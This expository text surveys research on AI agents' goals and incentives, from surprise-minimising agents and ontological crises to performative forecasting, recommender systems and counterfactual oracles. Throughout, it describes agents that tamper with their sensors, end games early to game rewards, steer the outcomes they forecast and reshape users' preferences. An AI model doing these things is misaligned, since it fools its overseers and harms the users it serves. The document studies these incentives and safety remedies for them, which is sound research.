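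Another approach is to look for signs that a measurement is false. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) suggests that this may be easier than extracting arbitrary knowledge from an AI system, because real and faked successes can differ in structure. Failed attempts at tampering may leave evidence, and a video contains many details that a fake would have to keep consistent. A single yes-or-no reading has too little structure to check in this way. The paper describes this optimism as quite speculative.

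### When the model changes

A goal can also lose its meaning when the agent learns a better model. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer tell which states meet its goal. He calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model.

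Goals about observations do not have this problem, because the possible observations stay the same when the model changes. AIXI can therefore keep maximising reward whatever it learns about the world. De Blanc still rejects this solution, because designers care about changes in the world and the agent may manipulate any signal that represents those changes.

He proposes translating the old goal into the new model. Suppose an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end, but the positions in between look the same. It then discovers that there are five positions. De Blanc's method looks for a mapping $\phi$ from the new positions to the old ones, and another mapping back, so that each model can predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. The new utility function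 is the old one applied to the translated position:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s'\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

The best mapping from ten runs of a simple search matched the two ends exactly, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end. The new middle position matched the second and third old positions about equally. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four old positions, the five new positions would have been worth 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the agent would go to the fourth new position.

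The method is impractical for large models, and de Blanc describes it as ad hoc. It also handles tampering poorly, because it compares states only by what the agent observes in them and what its actions lead to. Suppose the delivery robot's old model has a single state called "parcel on the step", and its new model has separate states for a real parcel and a photograph in front of the camera. If the two look the same and nothing the robot does can reveal the difference, the method cannot distinguish them, and the translated goal could value the photograph as highly as the parcel.

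### Utilities for unfinished histories

Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of utility functions over histories. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to the utility. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, if pressing a button for the first time at step $t$ is worth $1 - 1/t$, waiting one more step is always better.

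A suitably discounted version of Hibbard's utility function satisfies this condition, but so does the goal agent's test of its observations. The theorem therefore strengthens the mathematical basis for goals about the world, but it doesn't show designers how to choose a safe one.

Wyeth and Hutter also examine what an agent should do when a hypothesis stops making predictions partway through a history. This could mean that the agent has died and receives nothing more, or that it does not know what comes next. In the second case, the agent can assume the worst continuation that its utility function allows, a calculation called a Choquet integral.

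The choice can reverse the agent's behaviour. Their earlier example favoured a safe action that pays 1 over a dangerous one that pays 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction, because the end counted as death. Suppose instead that it means ignorance. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation is a reward of 1 at every later step. The dangerous policy then earns at least 1 at every step, plus an extra 1 for as long as the interaction lasts:

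$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\left(1 + 2^{-t}\right) = 1 + \frac{1}{3} = \frac{4}{3}$$

The dangerous policy is now better than the safe one, which is still worth 1. If a reward of 0 were also possible, the worst continuation would be no reward, and both interpretations would favour the safe policy. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for treating the end of a hypothesis's predictions as death, but they also do not think that ignorance alone justifies assuming the worst.

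## Would an agent that wants to predict well make its surroundings dull?

Ring and Orseau's prediction agent can avoid mistakes by making the delusion box show endless zeros. At the five stations, it did just as well in the closet, where nothing changes. Some neuroscientists and philosophers think that people also act to avoid surprise, which raises the long-debated "dark room problem" of why anyone would ever leave a dark, silent room.

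In this debate, surprise means improbability. If an agent's model gives an observation $o$ the probability $P(o)$, its surprise in bits is

$$-\log_2 P(o)$$

An event the agent was sure of has a surprise of 0 bits, and either result of a fair coin toss has a surprise of 1 bit.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle holds that organisms perceive, learn and act so as to keep their surprise low over time. An organism usually can't calculate its surprise, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can calculate its free energy, which is never lower than the surprise:

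$$F = -\log_2 P(o) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s)\,\|\,P(s\mid o)\big)$$

Here $Q(s)$ is what the organism believes about the hidden state of the world, and $P(s\mid o)$ is what it would believe if it applied Bayes' rule perfectly. The second term measures how far apart these are and is zero when they match. The organism can reduce the second term by improving its beliefs, and the first by acting to change what it observes.

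The blog post *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy* quotes Friston as saying that his colleagues object to this idea because it implies they should just close their eyes "or head for a dark room". Closing your eyes is a form of sensor tampering, and heading for a dark room is environment simplification. Staying there would eventually kill you, but Sun and Firestone point out in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that even your death need not be surprising. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein's prediction for someone in the room: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

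### Surprise depends on what the agent expects

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the puzzle as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that a dark room has little variety but may still be very surprising to an agent whose model predicts something else. People expect light and food, so they leave. Some animals live in caves, and their models predict darkness.

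Suppose an agent's model assigns a 10% probability to darkness and 90% to light at each step. A step in the dark then produces $-\log_2 0.1 = 3.32$ bits of surprise, and a step in the light produces 0.15 bits. Over 100 steps, the agent accumulates 332 bits of surprise in a dark room and 15 in a lit one.

This reply works only if the agent's expectation stays fixed. Suppose instead that the agent starts as if it had already seen ten scenes, one of them dark, and sets the probability of darkness to the share of dark scenes so far. Its surprise is still 3.32 bits on the first step in the dark, but only 0.86 bits on the eleventh. If the world outside is varied enough that every step there brings 1 bit of surprise, an agent that plans at least 27 steps ahead will choose the dark room.

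According to Friston and colleagues, evolution gives organisms expectations that suit the places where they can survive. An artificial agent has no such history, so its designers must choose its expectations. Thornton, the information theorist, shows how much depends on this choice by imagining robots meant to film a football match. All minimise surprise, but each calculates probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears, one robot finds blobs unsurprising and does nothing. Another expects every surface to have a texture, so it wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. A third knows about football, recognises the blob as an elephant on the pitch and flees.

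Friston answers that evolution or a designer would select the robot with the lowest average surprise. But a robot that filmed a blank wall could also have very low surprise, so a designer who wanted a film of the match would have to select for that instead.

### Are these expectations really desires?

Sun and Firestone accept that an agent that expects to leave dark rooms would leave them, but they doubt that this explains anything. If people leave because they predict that they will, then people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and no behaviour could count against the theory. They compare this to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it rewarding.

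They also ask why a thirsty person would look for water. The person predicts that they are drinking when they are not, but they could remove that mismatch by changing the prediction instead of drinking. They couldn't do this if the prediction were fixed regardless of evidence, but people do go without water during a fast or a hunger strike.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), reply that organisms make optimistic predictions and give some of them great weight. An animal's body might keep predicting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, and this prediction makes the animal look for food. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations temporarily outweigh the body's.

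In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone imagine adding a drip and a thermostat to the dark room so that it meets all the body's expectations. They think people would still leave. They also argue that a prediction is optimistic only if it matches what somebody wants, so the reply they are answering assumes the desires the theory was meant to replace.

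Pessimistic predictions are a further problem for the idea that people act to make their predictions come true. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to keep watch, whereas the idea implies that they would order another round. Investors who expect a crash do not usually try to cause one.

Whether prediction can explain all human behaviour matters less to someone designing an artificial agent. But if a fixed expectation acts as a desire, a designer who uses one to keep an agent out of the dark room has given it a goal, which can go wrong in the same ways as any other goal.

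### A camera that always shows light

If $P$ is fixed, minimising surprise is equivalent to maximising the utility

$$u(h_t) = \log_2 P(o_t)$$

The term $\log_2 P(o)$ depends only on the observation. A designer can turn any reward $r(o)$ over a finite set of observations into an expectation by making $P(o)$ proportional to $2^{r(o)}$, because $\log_2 P(o)$ then equals the reward minus a constant. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, also notes that in practice such a preference works much like a reward function.

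The agent that expects light will therefore tamper with its camera if that is more reliable than lighting the room. Suppose its lamp fails on one step in twenty. If it uses the lamp, its average surprise is 0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 3.32 = 0.31 bits per step. If it tapes a photograph of a lit room over the lens, the image never fails and the average is 0.15 bits. An agent that expected a healthy blood-sugar reading would have the same reason to rig its meter, and might starve as a result.

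The fixed expectation also makes the agent's life more monotonous than its model predicts. An agent that spent 90% of its time in the light and 10% in the dark, as it expected to, would have an average surprise of 0.47 bits. It can lower that average by staying in the light all the time. The designers could specify what it should expect at each hour of the day, but a recording of an ordinary day would meet those expectations too.

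A designer can also attach preferences to the agent's beliefs about the world. In *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024) build agents whose preferences can cover both observations and belief states. When preferences apply to beliefs, a photograph of a lit room no longer helps the agent, as with Hibbard's agent, provided that the agent's model can tell the photograph from a room that is actually lit.

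### When is it worth leaving to learn something?

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), give another reply to Sun and Firestone. An agent that wants to avoid surprise over a long period should learn about the world now, even if this is briefly surprising. It should therefore choose actions by their expected free energy, which includes a bonus for information:

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 P(o)\big] - I(s;o)$$

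The first term is the surprise that the agent expects under plan $\pi$, measured against its preferences. The second is how much it expects to learn about the hidden state $s$ from the observation. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest $G$. *BRAIN* (2026) uses this method to manage mobile networks. If the system is unsure how well one part of a network is performing, it may give that part more capacity just to see whether data flow improves.

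Suppose a cave-dwelling agent prefers darkness, with probabilities of 0.9 for dark and 0.1 for light, and already knows its cave. Staying there has an expected free energy of 0.15. Outside, there could be any of $k$ equally likely landscapes, and one look would reveal which. Leaving then has an expected free energy of $3.32 - \log_2 k$. The agent leaves if

$$3.32 - \log_2 k < 0.15, \quad\text{that is,}\quad k > 9$$

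The agent leaves the cave if there are sixteen possible landscapes outside, but stays if there are eight. Once it has seen the landscape, it has nothing more to learn there and goes back to the cave.

The information term can also delay tampering. The agent that prefers light incurs a penalty 0.16 bits larger per step when it uses its unreliable lamp than when it looks at the photograph. If it learns nothing from the photograph, it will keep looking at the real room as long as it gains more than 0.16 bits of information per step by doing so.

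These calculations depend on how the designers define expected free energy. Seth and colleagues argue that the information term follows from the mathematics of planning ahead, but they note that there are several versions of expected free energy. Pazem and colleagues note this too, and add that the versions can balance exploring and meeting preferences differently. Sun and Firestone object that Seth and colleagues do not specify how far ahead the agent should plan, which could be a day or a lifetime.

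The kind of information an agent values also matters. In simulations from *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), an agent had to work out which of several hypotheses was correct. When it valued information about hidden states and its models' parameters, but not about which hypothesis was correct, it still could not decide between two plausible hypotheses after 32 trials. When it valued only information about hidden states, it ended up finding the two equally plausible.

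### Learning Tetris by avoiding surprise

Berseth, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tested what happens when reinforcement learning rewards an agent only for avoiding surprise. Their agent starts each episode with no fixed idea of what is normal. It fits a simple probability model $p_{\theta_t}$ to the states it has seen so far in that episode, and its reward is

$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_t}(s_{t+1})$$

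The agent can therefore make an unfamiliar state familiar by staying in it. Berseth and colleagues also give the agent the model's current settings, $\theta_t$, and the time, so that it can plan for this.

In one test, the agent played Tetris on a 4 × 10 board. The model records how often each square has been full. If every square has been empty 90% of the time, the reward is −6 bits for an empty board and −44 bits for a board with twelve full squares. The agent can keep the board looking familiar by clearing rows.

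The trained agent learned to play almost perfectly, about as well as an agent trained on the game's own score. Agents trained to seek novelty made ever more varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse. In a version of the shooting game Doom, the surprise-avoiding agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated human figure learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, while novelty-seeking agents jumped off. The figure also learned to hop forwards on a treadmill that was carrying it backwards.

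Berseth and colleagues chose worlds that change even if the agent does nothing. Blocks keep falling and enemies keep shooting, so the agent has to act to keep things as they were. They acknowledge that in a static world, doing nothing would be enough.

They also estimated the entropy of the states that different agents visited. The values are comparable only within a row:

| Game | Random agent | Novelty-seeking agent | Surprise-avoiding agent |
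|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| Assault | 181.8 | 193.1 | 124.9 |
| Carnival | 130.8 | 151.2 | 107.7 |
| Berzerk | 180.0 | 197.2 | 177.1 |
| River Raid | 269.1 | 264.4 | 274.9 |

The agent made Tetris much more predictable, but it had little effect on Berzerk and none of the intended effect on River Raid. An agent can learn something from avoiding surprise only if its actions can make its surroundings more predictable.

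### What the agents did when there was an easier way

Some of these agents also looked for places where little would happen. In Assault, a game about shooting down ships, the agent hid on the left of the screen, though it was still good at shooting. In another test, enemies chased the agent through a house with a room they could not enter. The doors moved between episodes, so the agent learned to search for them. This took skill and planning, and the agent accepted more surprise early on in return for much less later.

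Losing was sometimes the easiest way to avoid surprise. In Doom, agents learned to die as soon as possible, which returned them to a familiar starting position. In Tetris, they quickly stacked the pieces in a single tower to end the game. The reward in Tetris is never above zero, so extra steps can lower the total but never raise it. Wyeth and Hutter give a similar example, in which an agent does better by ending a series of losses.

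Berseth and colleagues prevented this by making the Doom player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, they reset the board after each loss but let the episode continue, so the agent could not escape by losing. The good results in these two games depended partly on removing an easier solution. But in the cliff task, the figure learned to avoid falling even when falls no longer ended the episode.

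None of these agents could interfere with its own observations. If the Tetris agent had been able to blank its view of the board, every square would soon have looked reliably empty, and its reward would have approached its maximum of zero. The same objective that led it to clear rows would then have favoured blanking its view. Berseth and colleagues note that the agent's behaviour depends strongly on which observations its designers include, and suggest using this to design tasks.

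The method can also produce strange goals. Berseth and colleagues loaded the agent's memory with pictures of a checkerboard before a game of Tetris, and the agent tried to arrange the blocks to match. It had acquired a preference for certain observations, much like Thornton's robot with the tartan flag.

Avoiding surprise may be more useful when combined with another reward than on its own. When Berseth and colleagues added it to a reward for walking, the simulated figure fell less often during training and learned to walk faster. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added it to a reward for managing energy use through prices, and energy use became steadier sooner. In both cases, the other reward gave the agent a reason to do more than keep its surroundings predictable. Another follow-up, by Chen, minimises future entropy to help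 agents cope with newly generated levels, according to *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022).

### Switching between calm and novelty

Other researchers have tried to combine avoiding surprise with seeking it. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier methods. Fickinger and colleagues had a surprise-seeking player compete against a surprise-avoiding one, which can make training unstable. Zhao and colleagues gave a single agent both sets of skills. Both methods switch between seeking and avoiding surprise after a fixed number of steps, whatever the environment is like.

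Hugessen and colleagues built two simple worlds to show why a fixed objective fails. In one, butterflies flew at random. The surprise-avoiding agent caught them because this stopped them from moving, while the surprise-seeking agent left them alone. In the other, a maze where nothing but the agent could move, the surprise-avoiding agent stood still, while the surprise-seeking agent explored and found the goal.

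Their own agent chooses between the two objectives at the start of each episode. It learns which to choose from a score based on how much the agent changes the entropy $H$ of its observations, compared with an agent that acts at random:

$$f = \left|\frac{H_{\text{agent}} - H_{\text{random}}}{H_{\text{random}}}\right|$$

If random behaviour in the maze gives an entropy of 10, standing still lowers it to 9 and exploring raises it to 16, then standing still scores 0.1 and exploring scores 0.6. The agent will therefore tend to explore. On a large map, catching butterflies lowers entropy a lot, so the agent will tend to avoid surprise. On a small map, catching and avoiding butterflies change the entropy by about the same amount, so the score gives the agent little reason to prefer either.

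In the maze, only this agent and the one that always sought surprise consistently found the goal. The method therefore got a trained agent out of a dark room without telling it what to look for. But the score measures only how much the agent changes what it observes, so an agent that could cover its camera would reduce $H_{\text{agent}}$ to zero and score 1. Exploring would score higher only if it more than doubled the entropy of random behaviour. In the maze it scored 0.6, so an agent there that could cover its camera would learn to do so.

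## Can a system that only forecasts still shape what it forecasts?

The surprise-avoiding agents in Tetris and Doom could make their worlds more predictable by moving blocks and dodging fireballs. A system that only answers questions about the future can also affect what happens, if anybody reads its answers. A newspaper that forecasts a bank run may cause one, because readers who believe it will withdraw their money.

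Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely, as when a forecast of crime brings in police who deter it.

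This differs from sensor tampering because the customer really does default and the bank's records are correct. If a forecaster benefits from making outcomes easier to predict, the risk is that it will simplify its environment.

### The forecast that comes true and the forecast that scores best

Suppose that publishing a probability $p$ makes an event happen with probability $q = 0.1 + 0.8p$. The forecaster's loss is the squared error, which is $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it does not. Its expected loss is

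$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = 0.1 + 0.6p - 0.6p^2$$

The same quantity equals $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The first term measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is.

| Published forecast | Actual probability | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
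| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Only the forecast of 0.5 is self-consistent (still correct after people have read it), but it also has the worst score available. A forecaster that minimises its loss will publish 0 or 1, accepting a small error because the event becomes much more predictable. These two forecasts score equally well, so if the event is a bank run, the forecaster has no reason based on score to prefer the one that saves the bank.

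Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who cannot affect an event minimizes its expected loss by reporting the event's true probability. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecaster cannot affect the event, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in a 1956 paper. Once the true probability $q$ depends on the forecast $p$, the forecaster can also reduce the second part of its expected loss, $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, by moving $q$ toward 0 or 1.

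Perdomo and colleagues call a self-consistent predictor "performatively stable" and the best-scoring one "performatively optimal". The two are close when the forecast has a weaker influence on the outcome. In a version of their coin example, a forecast of $p$ for heads gives heads a probability of $0.7 + 0.1(p - 0.5)$. The stable forecast is 72.2%, and the optimal one is 75%, although heads then comes up only 72.5% of the time.

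*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probabilities that result from making it, unless it gives some outcome zero probability. In simulations of 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

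A good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster has not influenced the outcomes it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that shape their data while making forecasts that no efficient statistical test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

### Which training methods find the incentive?

Whether a trained forecaster learns to publish extreme forecasts depends on whether its training accounts for their influence on outcomes. Suppose it publishes 0.6, which makes the event happen 58% of the time. If training treats the outcomes as given, the forecast looks slightly too high, so training lowers it a little at a time until it settles at 0.5. If training also accounts for the forecast's influence, raising the forecast reduces the loss, so the forecaster moves towards 1.

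Ordinary retraining on fresh data works in the first way, so here it converges on the worst-scoring forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) identifies a range of cases where this happens and treats it as a reason to look beyond stable predictors. But 0.5 is the right answer for someone who wants honest forecasts.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested which training methods lead learners to improve their scores by changing their own data. In their first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so it should predict zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes exactly zero on the next step, so a bad prediction now makes a later one easy.

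Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners in large populations often made the bad prediction, even though the measure of error had not changed.

In the second test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the learner's score by half a point immediately and raises it by one point on the next step. The designers set the learner to value only the current step, so it should always defect. A standard reinforcement learning method did so, but adding population-based training often produced cooperation.

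Part of the reason is that selection between learners can reward results over several steps, even if each learner considers only one. But cooperation also appeared when selection took place at every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happens because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is receiving the benefit when selection occurs. Even without selection, a similar correlation misled Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, into cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, though only when the researchers gave it a particular starting memory.

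The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's changes benefit a different learner. It brought the results of both tests close to normal, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

### Do recommender systems make people easier to predict?

A recommender system predicts what its users will click on and shows it to them. According to *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), Stuart Russell has argued that such a system can perform better by making its users more predictable.

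Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. They assumed that seeing an article increases a user's interest in similar ones, and that users return more often when they like the top article. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those trained this way also caused more change at the same accuracy.

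The researchers programmed the simulated users to change, so the simulation cannot show how much real people change, but it does show that a different training method can increase the effect. Context swapping did not help, perhaps because the copies of the site became different from each other and needed different recommendations.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, note that training a recommender for long-term results gives it a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. They trained a model of how preferences change on records of past interactions, then used it to predict a new recommender's effects before release. Designers can choose a range of changes they consider safe, such as those that would have happened without the recommender, and penalise changes outside it. The experiments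 were simulations.

Field data come from real users but often don't directly measure how predictable those users became. Krueger and colleagues cite two studies with this limitation. A 2014 study by Nguyen and others found that the range of items a recommender offered narrowed over time. A study of 50,000 American internet users by Flaxman and Goel found that heavier users of social media and search engines saw more opposing views, but that the ideological distance between users was also greater.

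*An Offer you Cannot Refuse* (2023) comes closer to Russell's claim. It uses a measure called "Barrier-to-Exit" to examine whether Amazon's book recommendations have made it harder over time for users to change their preferences. Even a clear rise in this measure would leave the cause uncertain. When a system keeps learning from its users, it is hard to tell whether it has learned about them, whether they have changed by themselves, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. The simulations support the claim that the incentive exists and that some training methods produce systems that act on it, but the field evidence is much less informative about how often this happens.

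### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

One remedy is to make sure that a forecast can earn a reward only if it has no readers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes this for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Occasionally, at random, an automated system hides the oracle's answer from people and checks it against what happens. In all other cases, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anybody reads the answer. Its reward is

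$$R' = I_E R$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. The oracle gains nothing from influencing readers, so with a proper scoring rule, its best answer is an honest forecast of what will happen if nobody sees it.

Suppose the event in the worked case has a 30% chance of happening without a forecast. The oracle answers 0.3, and if people read this, the chance becomes 34%. The oracle's answer is correct only if nobody reads it. Leaving out the forecast's own effect is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. The same omission is a disadvantage for an investor who wants to know the price of a stock after the forecast comes out.

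Feedback is also scarce. If one answer in a hundred stays hidden, the oracle can train only on that one, and a machine must be able to mark it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids hiding real answers by having the oracle plan as if nobody will read them. The quality of the answers then depends on how well the oracle models a world where nobody reads them.

### Ignoring the effect of the forecast

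Another approach is to let people read every forecast but train the forecaster as if its forecasts had no effect on the outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this type lead to forecasts that are self-consistent or nearly so. If there is more than one such forecast, the starting point can affect which one the method reaches.

In their model of a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Suppose the newspaper repeatedly replaces its forecast with the probability that the last forecast produced. If it starts at 55%, its forecasts fall towards 10%, and if it starts at 65%, they rise towards 90%. The newspaper is honest in both cases, and its training doesn't favour either result, but the bank's survival may depend on the newspaper's first guess.

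This approach also requires that nothing else in the forecaster's development rewards influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways it could fail. A model may search for the forecast with the best expected score. Selection between models may favour influential ones, either in training or through competition between companies. A model trained only on historical data may behave differently once it recognises that its forecasts can affect events. Finally, developers may build powerful models without gradient-based training. In Krueger's experiments, selection undid the protection.

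Changing the scoring rule is less promising. Oesterheld and colleagues show that with only two outcomes, a scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast as accurate as desired if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the stakes then vary absurdly with the forecast, as if an expert could win millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper scoring rule can achieve this accuracy. However, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model with two outcomes and audits.

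### Making forecasters compete

If a forecast affects the world only through a decision, the decision maker can ask the forecaster what would happen under each option, but this gives the forecaster a new way to influence the choice. Hudson repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm in which one option succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the first option, and the forecaster's expected score is −1 bit. If the forecaster claims that the first option succeeds only 20% of the time but is honest about the second, the decision maker takes the second, which is more predictable, and the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.81 bits.

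Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and giving each one its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering the decision towards a predictable option raises every forecaster's score equally, so none of them gains from it. If a second forecaster is honest and the decision maker believes the more favourable forecast for each option, the lie no longer changes the decision, and it leaves the liar 0.32 bits behind. Hudson proves that the decision maker takes the best option in every equilibrium, and that no symmetric scoring rule can achieve this unless it is zero-sum.

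He also trained models in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let them learn from their influence on decisions. Models trained with an ordinary score became more accurate about whichever action the decision maker took but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decisions stopped improving early on. With the zero-sum score, both accuracy and decisions kept improving. It also corrected models that had already learned to manipulate. When the score compared two different predictions from the same model, it corrected the manipulation faster and more fully than training that ignored the forecast's effects.

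The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. The options must also be specific enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish, so a forecast can still influence what the professor orders. A public forecast of a bank run is a harder case, because its effect passes through thousands of separate decisions.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

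*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes building a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts without goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a formal case for it. The predictor estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed set of data. Most text in the data is recorded as a claim that somebody made, so that the predictor has to explain human goals and falsehoods without learning to imitate them.

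Training must be "consequence-invariant", which means that it never rewards or selects a predictor because of what its published forecasts bring about. The predictor can still estimate those effects by treating publication as an intervention and calculating how likely an event is if the system publishes $p$. A separate program then looks for a forecast that would remain correct after publication. In the worked case, it would publish 0.5, even though that forecast has the worst score.

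For the bank run, the program would have to choose between 10%, 60% and 90%. Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit criteria that people can audit, such as picking the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. Under that rule, it would publish 10% and probably help to save the bank, so its forecast would still shape the outcome.

The safety argument concerns predictors that would cause serious harm even though a guardrail withholds answers that appear dangerous. Bengio and colleagues prove that

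$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, and $C$ limits how much training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and $C$ is small because training never rewards harmful effects. The theorem assumes a finite $C$ exists, and nobody has measured either number for a real system.

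Consequence-invariance also has gaps. In one example, forecasts influence whether a number goes up or down. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot steer the number towards a value such as 5 from both sides, because the rule treats 5 and −5 alike. But it could steer the number towards zero, which is the same distance from both. The argument also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or any agent built around the predictor.

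The training rules forbid choosing between versions of the predictor by how accurate their forecasts were after release. This excludes the kind of selection that caused trouble in Krueger's tests. Developers therefore must not keep whichever version has the best record with real users, though that is a natural way to choose a forecasting product. Customers who switched to the most accurate service would apply the same selection from outside.

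## Does seeking information keep an agent attending to the world?

A forecaster scores best in a world where nothing surprising happens. An information-seeking agent gets no reward in such a world, so it has a reason to keep observing whatever it does not yet understand. The earlier entropy-seeking agent had a weaker reason, because it valued random outcomes, such as coin tosses, as highly as observations that taught it something.

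### Separating information from noise

Orseau proposed the first knowledge-seeking agent in 2011 as an alternative to agents that need a teacher to define their rewards. Its only goal is to explore its world. Like AIXI, it puts a weight $w_\nu$ on each hypothesis $\nu$ about the world, and it forecasts by averaging over them:

$$\xi(o) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(o)$$

Here $\nu(o)$ is the probability that the hypothesis gives to $o$, which can be one observation or a whole string of them, if the agent follows a particular plan. The entropy-seeking agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

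$$V_H = -\sum_o \xi(o)\log_2 \xi(o)$$

In 2013, Orseau et al. replaced this with the expected change in the agent's beliefs:

$$V_I = \sum_\nu w_\nu \sum_o \nu(o)\log_2\frac{\nu(o)}{\xi(o)}$$

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines both values for plans of any finite length. The second measures how far the hypotheses' forecasts differ from their average. If all the hypotheses make the same forecast, every logarithm is zero and the agent expects to learn nothing, however uncertain that forecast is.

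Subtracting one value from the other leaves the average entropy that the hypotheses themselves predict. Aslanides and colleagues describe the two parts as uncertainty, which comes from the weights, and noise, which comes from the hypotheses. For one toss of a coin, the values in bits are:

| What the agent believes about the coin | Entropy | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly fair | 1 | 0 | 1 |
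| Two-headed or two-tailed, equally likely | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fair or two-headed, equally likely | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.5 |

An entropy-seeking agent does not distinguish between the first two coins, but it can learn something only from the second, because one toss settles which coin it is.

A deterministic world has no noise, so the two values are equal. According to Leike and Hutter's summary of the theorems, both agents are then "strongly asymptotically optimal", meaning the value of what they do approaches the best achievable value.

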